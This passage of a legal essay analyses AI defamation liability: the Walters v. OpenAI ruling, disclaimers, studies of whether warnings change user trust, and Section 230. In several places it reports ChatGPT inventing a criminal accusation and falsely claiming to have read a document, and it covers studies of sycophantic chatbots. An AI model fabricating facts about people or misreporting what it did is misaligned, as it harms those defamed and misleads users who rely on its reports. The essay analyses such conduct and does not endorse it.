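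The argument fails at its second step, which treats a risk of error as if it removed the factual claim. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, made this objection in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). A newspaper that falsely reports that its research has revealed someone's crime cannot avoid liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate. A line on the front page saying "Warning: We may sometimes publish inaccurate information" is an even weaker defence. He adds that a person who writes "I may be misremembering" before a false claim about someone's conviction can also be liable.

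Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, accepts the comparison between chatbots and newspapers. Newspaper readers know that papers sometimes get things wrong, but they still reasonably treat a particular story as factual. The same goes for users of a chatbot that is usually right. A voter who knew how chatbots did in the 2026 election tests would have good reason to check an important answer, but would still take it as information about the election.

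Even the advice to check outputs supports this reading, because people check a statement when it might be true and it matters whether it is. Riehl searched for a case number because he thought the accusation might be true. The judge's phrase "without attempting to verify it" therefore fits awkwardly with her conclusion, since a reader who needs to verify an accusation already takes it as a claim of fact.

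OpenAI had precedents in which cautious wording mattered. In one, a court gave weight to "cautionary terms" when a litigant described an opponent's lawsuit as a device to avoid paying. In another, the defendant predicted that an audit "should prove" fraud, in a document that disclaimed the accuracy of its information. In a third, a consumer organisation advised caution about a charity. Walters replied that those defendants had given opinions, predictions or advice, whereas ChatGPT had stated specific facts and OpenAI had supplied only generic disclaimers. The audit case helps OpenAI most because it involved a general disclaimer, but the disputed statement in that case predicted what a real audit would show, while ChatGPT named a plaintiff, a defendant and a crime.

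A hedge within a sentence is more useful to a reader than a standing notice. For example, "I found no reliable record, but one forum post suggests a conviction" shows which claim is weak and why, though it might still be defamatory under *Milkovich*. A footer that appears under every answer doesn't help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Warnings and labels

A label such as "fiction" differs from a warning about mistakes because it describes the kind of text. An invented conviction in a novel is not a mistake. Volokh accepts that a disclaimer describing a text as fiction, parody or a hypothetical may well prevent liability. If Riehl had asked for a short story about a corrupt treasurer, the same words would have had a different meaning.

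Even that label does not always protect the writer. Walters cited a Georgia decision that the test is whether readers could reasonably understand the disputed passage as describing actual facts about the plaintiff, not whether the story "is or is not characterized as fiction or humor". An author who puts a recognisable neighbour into a novel and accuses the neighbour of a real crime can still face a claim. If "a novel" on the cover is not conclusive, it is hard to see why a warning that an AI "may produce inaccurate information" should be.

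Microsoft's former description of Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" came closer to labeling its output as fiction than OpenAI's warnings did. But few people use an assistant in their office software for entertainment. A court that looked at the whole context would have to weigh the phrase against the uses Microsoft sold Copilot for.

Walters made a similar point about ChatGPT. He argued that OpenAI offered it to the public as a research tool, and that users do not read a research tool's output as fiction or satire. But a tool can be useful for research without every answer being reliable. Walters also compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story with "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". The comparison is fair as far as meaning goes, but less fair to a vendor whose product at first refuses a request, as ChatGPT did.

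In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh suggested that the strongest argument for immunity might be that AI output gives users a valuable first attempt at their research. Riehl used it much like this: he doubted the answer, looked for evidence and made a phone call. But an employer might read one answer about an applicant and move on to the next CV without checking it. The theory concerns the social value of tentative answers, which can still be statements of fact.

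### The vendor's marketing as context

Musser and colleagues argued that if a vendor's warnings count as context, its marketing must too. OpenAI promoted GPT-4 for its "greater accuracy", publicised its models' scores on standardised tests and launched a search product. They wrote that it would defeat the purpose of defamation law to let a company market its tools as accurate while claiming that no reasonable person could ever believe them.

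A reasonable reader who has seen both "answers you can trust" and "AI can make mistakes" will probably conclude that the product is reliable but imperfect. The same is true of most reference works and newspapers, and their statements about people can still be defamatory.

The marketing evidence was much weaker in Riehl's case. He was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, not GPT-4, and OpenAI launched its search product more than a year after his conversation. Musser and colleagues did not point to evidence that he had seen or relied on any of the advertising. Goldman's account of the ruling discusses the disclaimers but mentions no finding about marketing. A future plaintiff could fill this gap with the reader's testimony about what the vendor had promised, or with promotional text that appeared on the same screen as the false answer.

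Musser and colleagues treated ChatGPT's replies as assurances. They wrote that if ChatGPT had not contradicted its statement that it could not read documents, a reasonable user might have inferred that anything it said afterward was invented. Instead, it claimed to have read the document and called it genuine. A specific claim to have read a source is more persuasive than a marketing slogan, and this one came after the general warnings.

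AEI views the outcome in *Walters* more favourably, arguing that it encourages AI companies to be open about their products' flaws. Vendors do need some reason to publish warnings that may put customers off. But a footer is easy to add, and if it could defeat every defamation claim at the first element, a vendor whose product often fabricated would be as safe from those claims as one that had worked hard to reduce fabrication. Goldman notes that if the disclaimers are enough to negate liability, "this litigation genre is moot".

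### What Riehl believed

OpenAI also made a narrower, considerably stronger argument. Riehl had the real complaint, knew that Walters had never been treasurer, and had just seen an accurate summary of the same document. A reader with that information could hardly take the output as an accurate summary of the complaint. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) quotes the finding as being about a reasonable reader "in [the journalist]'s position", which suggests that these facts mattered.

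Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, says the judge adopted all of its arguments, which would include the broad one. The passages Goldman quotes are narrower because they repeatedly refer to what this user knew. Either way, a Georgia trial court's decision does not bind courts elsewhere.

The evidence of what Riehl himself believed, as distinct from what a reasonable reader would have believed, was mixed. OpenAI quoted his testimony that he "knew something was off" and that parts of the output were "nonsensical". Walters quoted other parts of the same deposition, in which Riehl called the statements "very convincing" and said, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl's business partner had agreed that the statements could be true. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Riehl had at one point suspected that ChatGPT was describing some other lawsuit, found in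 files that were not public.

These accounts are easier to reconcile than either side suggested. Riehl could know that the output was a bad summary of the foundation's lawsuit and still wonder whether his friend had done something wrong. On summary judgment, a judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the party resisting the motion, here Walters. The passages Walters quoted seem enough to create a dispute about whether Riehl believed the accusation for part of that hour and a half. OpenAI answered that no reasonable user would have held that suspicion, which returns the case to the objective test.

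Disbelieving a statement is also different from not understanding it as factual. OpenAI relied on a rule that words are not defamatory if the recipient "did not in fact so understand" them. A reader who misses an insinuation, or takes it as a joke, has not understood it in a defamatory sense, but a reader who understands an accusation and thinks it is a lie has. OpenAI also cited decisions that a statement is not defamatory if none of its recipients believed it. Those decisions make some sense, since a reputation survives an accusation nobody believes, but that reason concerns harm. The accusation is still a statement of fact, and the vendor has no protection when the next reader believes it.

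The judge also included many of Riehl's personal characteristics in the objective test, treating his experience with ChatGPT, his possession of the complaint and his knowledge of the foundation as part of the reasonable reader's "position". Some of this is unavoidable, since a message to one person has only that person's context. But the more of that context a court includes, the less we can infer from its decision about any other user.

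### Four other readers

The first example is a sceptical expert, a recruiter who uses chatbots every day and knows that they fabricate. She asks about the hypothetical applicant and reads that he was convicted of fraud. She has Riehl's general doubts but none of his inside knowledge, and no court file to compare with the answer. She may think it only 20% likely to be true, but that is still reason enough to choose an equally good candidate instead. *Walters* would help the vendor if general scepticism were sufficient, but the court did not have to decide this, because Riehl had much better reasons for doubt.

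A first-time user is a harder case for the vendor. He has seen the login notice and the footer, but he has never caught a chatbot in a fabrication. If he asks about a stranger and receives a name, a court and a sentence length, he has little reason to read the answer as anything but a report of a conviction. Musser and colleagues stressed in 2024 that people had no settled expectations about how language models behave, which made it implausible that no reasonable user could be misled. More people have since learned about hallucinations, but more have also found chatbots useful and usually right, so greater familiarity does not clearly favour the vendor.

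Someone who types a company's name into a search engine is using a tool she relies on to find facts, and the AI summary above the ordinary results comes with links. She has not logged in to a chatbot, clicked through a notice or received a refusal before reading the false answer. OpenAI cited *Knievel v. ESPN* for the principle that web users view a page in the context of the links that led them there. It did so to have the court read Riehl's whole chat, but the same principle would put a search summary in the context of pages that readers consult for information.

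The argument that outputs are not factual is probably weakest here, and courts have cases in which to consider it. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a collection of posts on AI defamation, reports that a federal court sent a business's lawsuit against Google back to Minnesota state court because Google missed a deadline. The ruling decided which court should hear the case, not what the summary meant. Another plaintiff alleges that Google's AI falsely described him as a convicted murderer.

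The last reader is the recruitment agency, which sees only the employer's email, without the footer. The email states plainly that the applicant has a fraud conviction. A warning the agency never received cannot affect how a reasonable person in its position would understand the email. OpenAI's first premise, that users were warned, is true but irrelevant here because the agency is not a user. The vendor may still deny responsibility for what the employer chose to forward, but it would need an argument that doesn't depend on how the agency would understand the email.

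OpenAI's policy in 2023 asked people who published its models' output to disclose where the text came from. In the suggested disclosure, the author said they had "reviewed, edited, and revised" the generated language and took "ultimate responsibility" for it. An agency that read this under the employer's email would have more reason to believe the conviction was real, because a person had apparently checked the text.

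## Whether warnings change what users believe

The judge in *Walters* thought ChatGPT's warnings would affect how a reasonable reader understood its answers. Most experiments with actual readers suggest that a general warning does little. A detailed warning can make people trust AI somewhat less overall, but it rarely changes what they do with a particular answer.

A user who knows that chatbots make mistakes may not doubt a particular answer, and a user who doubts an answer may not check it against another source. The employer in the hypothetical case could learn from the footer that chatbots make mistakes and still believe that the applicant had a fraud conviction. Or it could doubt the conviction but not look it up.

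*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of the research, makes a similar distinction. It also considers reliance, meaning whether the answer affects the user's decision. All 18 studies in its summary table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and only two examined doubt. Researchers therefore often infer that people doubted an answer when they did not follow it.

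### Experiments on general warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the wording of ChatGPT's footer on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses in three ambiguous cases, then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had rejected. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it.

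This is weaker evidence against warnings than the title suggests. The students gave ChatGPT's advice little weight in either group, so there was little reliance for the warning to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 2.59.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the same wording on a broader group. In the first experiment, 603 US adults read either a neutral article or a one-sided, ChatGPT-written case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some saw ChatGPT's disclaimer afterward, while others read a 174-word explanation beforehand of why AI text can be biased or false. Everyone rated, from 0 to 10, their trust in AI-generated information and their agreement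 with statements about trickle-down economics.

The disclaimer had no detectable effect on either rating. The longer explanation lowered trust in AI, but people who read it were about as persuaded by the AI-generated article as those who had not.

A second experiment, with 620 people, used an article containing invented experts and statistics. A general explanation of AI's faults again lowered trust, but its effect on agreement with the article was not statistically significant (d = 0.25, or a quarter of a standard deviation). Some participants instead read a note after the article saying that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading. The note reduced agreement (d = 0.36), but the two approaches' effects did not differ significantly. Only people who received both held views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the misleading arguments.

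The largest of these experiments on warnings tested flattery rather than false facts. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. A banner stayed on screen throughout. A banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human" made no detectable difference. Banners warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when the users were wrong lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not detectably change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

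This result may not apply to fabricated outputs, because people may find it harder to discount praise than a claim about a stranger. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether warnings about hallucinations have the same weakness.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. After answering, participants saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers had arranged for the advice to be wrong about half the time. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know the full context. Another group saw coloured highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability.

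The table covers cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. The ratio is the rate at which people followed good advice divided by the rate at which they followed bad advice, so a ratio of 1 means they could not tell the two apart.

| LSAT advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer after each answer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
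| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |

With the disclaimer, people followed 44% of the bad advice instead of 56%, and they were no less willing to follow good advice. The disclaimer significantly improved the ratio in this task (p = 0.04), but not in a second task, estimating how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Bo and colleagues compared this ratio 12 times across the two tasks and three kinds of intervention, and only the improvement in the first task was significant, so it could easily be a chance result.

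If the effect is real, it may have occurred because participants had already worked out their own answers and the reminder came at the end of the advice itself, where they would probably read it. An employer who asks a chatbot about a stranger has no answer of its own to compare with the chatbot's. Bo and colleagues also suspect that people would start to ignore the reminder after seeing it many times.

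### Why people who know that AI errs still believe it

A standing footer appears under every answer, so it can only lower a reader's confidence in all of them. Suppose the footer lowers the employer's confidence that the fraud conviction is real from 95% to 85% (these figures are invented). The warning has had some effect, but the employer will still reject the applicant.

Users also find it hard to act on doubt when they don't know the subject. Spearing and colleagues suggest that their participants distrusted AI but did not know enough economics to find the flaws in the article. Even expertise may not be enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors did worse than those whose suggestions were error-free. The course did not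 fully protect them, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, since every participant had taken it.

Checking takes time, and many people skip it even when they have doubts. In F-Secure's survey *AI chatbots* (2026), 80.9% of chatbot users said they sometimes felt uncertain when using one, yet 35.5% said they rarely or never checked answers that sounded confident. People may misreport their habits, and F-Secure, which sells online protection, has an interest in worrying results. Still, awareness of risk seems much more common than regular checking.

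More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which describing where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect its errors in three domains. A vendor could tell users that its model often invents facts about people with little written about them online. That would at least give the employer a reason to check an answer about an ordinary applicant more carefully than one about a famous politician.

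### Uncertainty expressed in the answer

An answer's wording can indicate how reliable it is, but models have tended to sound confident. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that readers take an unhedged statement as a confident one. It attributes this confident tone partly to training, because the people who rate answers often prefer confident ones, whether or not the answers are correct.

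In experiments with 301 people, users overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they came with its ordinary explanations (UC Irvine, 2025). The gap between perceived and actual accuracy narrowed when the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal confidence, according to Blanchard and colleagues.

Showing users that an AI answer may be unreliable can reduce their trust in it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as vaccines, immigration and inflation. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale for qualities such as accuracy and trustworthiness. Colour-coding the claims by how well other web content supported them lowered trust by an average of 0.157 points across two versions of the design. Answers that highlighted only the doubtful claims scored 0.338 points lower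 than answers that also highlighted the well-supported ones.

But lower trust helps only if users distrust the answers that are wrong. The highlighting in the LSAT experiment made people reject more bad advice, but they also seemed to follow less of the good advice, though the drop was not statistically significant. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites similar research in which numerical confidence scores brought users' trust closer to the model's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. Users could not tell which of the answers with the same score were wrong. And if a model were confident about an invented conviction, the employer would get no warning.

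### Source links and how often people check them

Links make an answer easier to check, but they also make it look already checked. Li and Aral found that adding links raised trust by 0.091 points, and that replacing one link with a broken or irrelevant one made no detectable difference. Participants could discover the problem only by opening that link, and most presumably did not.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. People who checked the citations reported less trust, but they chose whether to check, so some may have checked because they already had doubts.

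By contrast, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants in which sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did visible inconsistencies within an explanation. Explanations in general increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. These results are compatible if links help people who open them but reassure those who don't. The overall effect of adding links would then depend on how many people open them.

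Good figures on how often users open source links are scarce. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) says that users rarely verify answers systematically, but gives no rate for opening links. Li and Aral counted all clicks on a page, not just clicks on sources, though they did find that people who trusted the AI more spent less time on its answers. Records of real conversations show what users say next but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains, mostly not what they believe or later decide. A user who opens another tab to check an answer looks the same in a chat log as one who simply accepts it.

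### Whether users see a warning at all

Most of these experiments made the warning easy to notice. The medical students saw a prominent warning, and the participants who discussed their conflicts had a banner above the chat. A small line at the bottom of a familiar app probably gets less attention, but these studies did not measure how much less.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) tested disclaimer placement on 52 people, most of them highly educated. They read short passages with a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer in small or bold type at the end, or no disclaimer. Placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for bold type, which suggests that these ratings are a very poor measure of actual influence. Todkar interprets some of the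 results as "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring standard notices, but the study did not track what people looked at.

Warnings inside AI answers have become less common, at least in medicine. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers stating that the model was not a doctor or could not give medical advice fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

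The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the starting point is uncertain. The 2025 figure covers four models, two of which gave no disclaimers at all. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful to a patient than a reminder that a chatbot has no medical licence. They also tested the models through developer interfaces, so they would have missed any footer that a consumer app adds.

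They report a similar fall for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure does not match their breakdown. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, and an equally weighted average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

It is unclear why the disclaimers disappeared. A researcher quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* suggests that companies may be trying to win users' trust as they compete for business. Sharma and colleagues found that models better at reading medical images gave fewer disclaimers, so vendors may have thought the warnings less necessary.

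### Advertising, product names and statements about other people

Very few experiments test whether advertising or a product's name changes how much people believe an AI answer. Blanchard and colleagues argue that marketing a tool as reliable can suppress the doubt that a disclaimer is meant to raise. This is plausible, but they describe the effect of branded interfaces as understudied. None of the experiments described here compared a slogan such as "answers you can trust" with a neutral description of the same product.

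In their first experiment, Spearing and colleagues gave one group a 169-word passage praising AI's access to knowledge and its makers' safeguards. The passage had no detectable effect on trust in AI or on agreement with a misleading article. But reading one passage in a survey is a poor substitute for seeing years of advertising, and the passage praised AI systems in general rather than a particular product.

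Li and Aral used text adapted from Google's description of its AI search. The text described the system as able to "significantly mitigate" hallucinations, then listed inaccurate facts among its limitations. It left trust almost unchanged on average, with a difference of −0.011 points, but significantly increased trust among people who had never used generative AI. A vendor that explains both its product's strengths and its flaws may therefore reassure inexperienced users.

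These experiments are also hard to apply to defamation, which concerns what readers come to believe about somebody else. Most of them measured how people used AI to answer a question, make a diagnosis or think about their own behaviour. Spearing's participants were more like the readers in a defamation case, because they read a text they had not asked for and then gave their views on its subject, but that subject was economic policy rather than a person.

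People may be less careful when their mistakes harm someone else. A patient who acts on a false medical answer may suffer for it, while an employer that wrongly rejects one applicant can usually hire another. In a more relevant experiment, researchers would show recruiters an answer that falsely accuses an invented applicant, with and without the footer and the vendor's slogan. They would ask the recruiters how likely the accusation was to be true, and record whether they checked it and whom they chose to interview. The results would still describe typical readers, whereas a court has to decide what a reasonable reader would have understood.

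## Whose statement it is under Section 230 and European law

Even if the employer in the hypothetical case believed the chatbot's answer, and a court finds that any reasonable reader would have, a US vendor could escape liability if the law treats the answer as someone else's statement. A newspaper that repeats another person's libel is generally as liable as the person who wrote it, but online services have had much wider protection since 1996. The typical dispute at that time concerned a message one user had posted about somebody else.

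### The statute and the material-contribution test

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) stops courts from treating the provider of an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". To get this protection, a vendor must show that it runs such a service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the information came from someone else. A chatbot on a website almost certainly counts as a service, and a defamation claim always treats the defendant as a publisher. So most of the argument is about whether the information came from "another" provider.

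The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Because of the words "in part", one statement can have two providers. A vendor that is one of them loses protection for that statement even if a user supplied the rest.

A literal reading of "development" could include correcting a user's spelling. The Ninth Circuit set the leading limit on the word in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people who wanted to share housing, and it required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The court held that a website develops unlawful content by "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2008), and that adding to the content in some general way is not enough. The site lost its protection for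 the questions it required users to answer but kept it for a comments box where they could write what they liked.

A partial dissent, reproduced by Cetient, complained that the majority had rewritten the statute by confusing whether the content was unlawful with whether the host was immune. The objection has some force, but the majority's test suits defamation well. A libel is unlawful because of the false and damaging fact it contains, so a court can ask who supplied that fact. A company makes an accusation more false if it changes "arrested" to "convicted", but not if it only corrects the grammar.

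### The case for immunity

One argument for immunity is that a model's output could qualify for protection because it derives from third-party material. The model learned from text that other people wrote, and if it searches the web, it also draws on pages that other people published. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) cites the law professor Jess Miers as defending this view in 2023.

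The user also contributes to the output, because a chatbot produces nothing without a prompt. A user who types "write an article saying that my neighbour takes bribes" has supplied the accusation. A vendor can also argue that its tool is neutral, since the same system handles every request and no employee chooses what it will say about a particular person. In *Obado v. Magedson* (2014), a district court protected search results partly because the search engine's algorithm used neutral and objective criteria.

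The statute offers some support for protecting AI summaries. The services it covers include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and summarising a web page looks much like digesting it. Justice Neil Gorsuch said at the 2023 oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* that artificial intelligence generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking or digesting content and "is not protected". His remark is not binding, but it points to a weakness in the argument. The list describes what kind of company can claim protection, and the company must still show that another provider supplied the information.

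### The case against immunity

Opponents of immunity point out that the system composes new sentences. Both of the legislators who wrote the statute oppose immunity for chatbots. According to *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026), Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, said in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates content that is later challenged as illegal, "Section 230 will not ...". Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, told Gizmodo that the law does not protect chatbots "for content they generate" (*Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass*). Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades after passing it, but the definition's reference to "creation" supports their reading.

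Henderson and colleagues agree about basic language models. Section 230 protects those who host or pass on what others created, and such a model generates new text. Volokh has a good answer to the argument that a model only remixes its training data. As the Daily Journal summarises it, all human speech rearranges words and patterns the speaker has met before, and this does not excuse someone who assembles them into a libel.

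He also objects that immunity would leave the person described with no one to sue. When a social network's user posts a lie, Section 230 protects the network, but the victim can still sue the user. If an employer asks a chatbot an innocent question about an applicant and the chatbot invents a conviction, neither the employer nor any website has accused the applicant, so only the vendor is left to answer for a false statement that damages the applicant's career.

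Miers now thinks that Section 230 does not cover vendors. She told Brown that chatbots produce speech reflecting "the developers' own editorial framing", which makes their providers at least partial creators. She would prefer a new immunity designed for AI, and finds it hard to justify liability when a vendor has taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately gets around them. Goldman has suggested that the law might treat the model and the user as co-creators, but under the statute's existing definition a co-creator is responsible "in part".

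### A quotation, a summary and an invention

The two sides' arguments lead to different results for different outputs. In the first example, a blog falsely states that the applicant was convicted of fraud, and the chatbot quotes the sentence word for word with a link, so the vendor should win. Henderson and colleagues consider simple quotation immune because it resembles the search snippets that courts have long protected. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court accepted that Google's automatic snippets might count as separate creations, but protected them because they came entirely from the pages Google found.

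Quotation can still mislead. In one example from the same article, a system that could only copy text answered the question "What should I do during a seizure?" with a medical site's list of things *not* to do. Every word came from the site, but the system made the list dangerous by presenting it as advice. Henderson and colleagues think that Section 230 would not protect false context that the system adds. *O'Kroley* complicates their view, because Google won even though its snippet had run the plaintiff's name together with an unrelated criminal case.

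In the second example, the chatbot reads the same blog and restates in its own words the blog's false claim that the applicant has a fraud conviction. Under *Roommates.com*, the vendor can argue that it contributed nothing to what made the statement unlawful, and this seems to me the better reading of the test. This result is also the most uncertain of the three. Henderson and colleagues expect a complicated inquiry into how much of a summary comes from its sources and how much the system generated. A plaintiff would look for small changes from the source. If the blog reported a rumour and the chatbot reported a conviction, the vendor has supplied the most damaging part.

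In the third example, the chatbot invents a conviction that no source mentions. The argument for immunity is very weak here because no other provider supplied the false claim, even if every individual word or source came from someone else. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which Google's AI summary falsely called a newspaper illustrator a murderer. The illustrator's name had appeared only in the credits of a story about an old murder, and the system made the false connection itself.

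A plaintiff may have trouble proving that an output belongs in this last group. The Daily Journal writes that the remix argument should fail if the plaintiff can show that the false information never existed before the chatbot published it. Nobody outside the company can search a model's training data, and proving that a sentence appears nowhere on the internet is even harder. Since the vendor is the one seeking protection, it would make sense to require the vendor to identify the other provider. Systems that cite their sources make the task easier for both sides, since anyone can compare the answer with the linked pages.

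The way a vendor trains its model may also affect its claim to immunity. Many vendors pay people to write and rate sample answers, which makes the model safer and more accurate. Henderson and colleagues note that this also makes the vendor look more like a company writing its own material, so improving accuracy this way could weaken the claim. Relying on ratings from ordinary users would strengthen the claim but leave the model open to manipulation.

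Deployers may be in a better position than vendors. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a site that hosts chatbots built entirely by other companies. The site can say that the output came from another provider, the company that built the model. A recruitment platform that uses a vendor's model could try the same argument, but it would be less convincing if the platform wrote the instructions, chose the documents the model reads, or told the model to produce a verdict on each candidate.

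### What courts have decided about generative AI

Fortune (2025) reported in October that no court had yet ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. The closest case was *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), in which a businessman sued over advertisements that falsely showed him endorsing cryptocurrency schemes. A California federal court let the case continue because the parties disagreed about how far Meta's tools had shaped the advertisements.

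Judge Richard Seeborg of the same court went further on March 24, 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta*. The plaintiffs had lost money on nearly worthless shares after clicking on fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They said the scammers had used three of Meta's advertising tools (Tushnet, 2026, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). One tool chose an advertisement's layout and placement, another mixed and matched text and images supplied by the advertiser, and the third used generative AI to create new text and images.

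Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything unlawful. The judge disagreed, relying partly on an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked the third tool for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns". The tool added promises that were not in the request, including steady income from "our proven system". The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes the judge's reasoning that the tool would not have produced the words without the scammers' "inspiration", "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

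His reasoning is strongest on the text that the AI wrote, because the false promises made the advertisements unlawful. It is weaker where he suggests, following *Forrest*, that adjusting an advertisement's appearance to attract more clicks could be enough. A better layout may help a fraud succeed without making the advertisement any more false. The ruling came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so he did not find that Meta's AI had written the false statements that deceived them.

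On the same day, the same judge reached the opposite result in *Suddeth v. Meta*. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread fraudulent advertisements to more people. The case did not concern AI-written text, although lawyers often discuss the two cases together. According to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge held that the scammers alone had created the false content and that Section 230 barred the claims. Together, the rulings treat distributing someone else's falsehood differently from helping to write it.

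In June 2026 the judge dismissed the *Bouck* case because federal securities law prohibits this kind of state-law claim over false statements that lead people to buy shares. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta made the statements, and that same argument exposed their claims to the securities law. In July, another judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason. A defamation plaintiff would not have this problem, because a defamation claim requires the vendor to be the publisher anyway.

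If *Bouck* is right about Section 230, the hypothetical applicant has a stronger argument than the investors did, because the employer only asked what was known about the applicant. The scammers asked Meta's tool for a dubious promise, and it produced more of them.

Other courts have considered AI that sorts or recommends content. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a California federal court held that a platform does not lose protection by using AI to moderate what users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia refused to protect an algorithm that had recommended a dangerous video to a child. Neither case concerned text that AI had written. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring wrote that courts had still not decided whether AI products that summarise or transform content are protected.

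That month the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the federal courts in California, also made Section 230 less useful to companies that do qualify. It held that the statute is a defence against liability and does not give immunity from being sued, as Masnick (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* on the technology site Techdirt. Masnick thinks the statute's main benefit was ending weak cases early, before defendants had spent much on lawyers. A vendor that expects to win may now have to pay for more of the lawsuit first.

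### Why vendors have not relied on it

OpenAI did not raise Section 230 as a defense in *Walters*. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, sees this as a tactical choice. OpenAI had good arguments about meaning, fault and damages, and a ruling that Section 230 did not apply could have hurt it in every later case. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner says the statute has not played a central role in the few tort suits individuals have brought against AI companies.

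The defence would also have been awkward on the facts, because OpenAI would have had to name another provider of the invented lawsuit. Riehl had supplied passages from the real complaint, its web address and some questions, but none of these accused Walters of embezzlement.

Some AI companies have relied on the First Amendment, which can conflict with a Section 230 defence. The chatbot company Character.AI argued in an early motion that the Constitution's protection of expressive speech barred private tort claims over its chatbots' output, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. A vendor that calls the output its own protected expression can hardly also argue, for Section 230, that someone else provided it. It can partly avoid this conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information, which does not depend on who the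 speaker is.

Defendants may still try a Section 230 defence, even though it has been absent so far. Lawsuits over AI output continue to reach the courts, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed to end one in July. A vendor whose system had closely paraphrased a false news article would have a much better reason to invoke Section 230 than OpenAI had.

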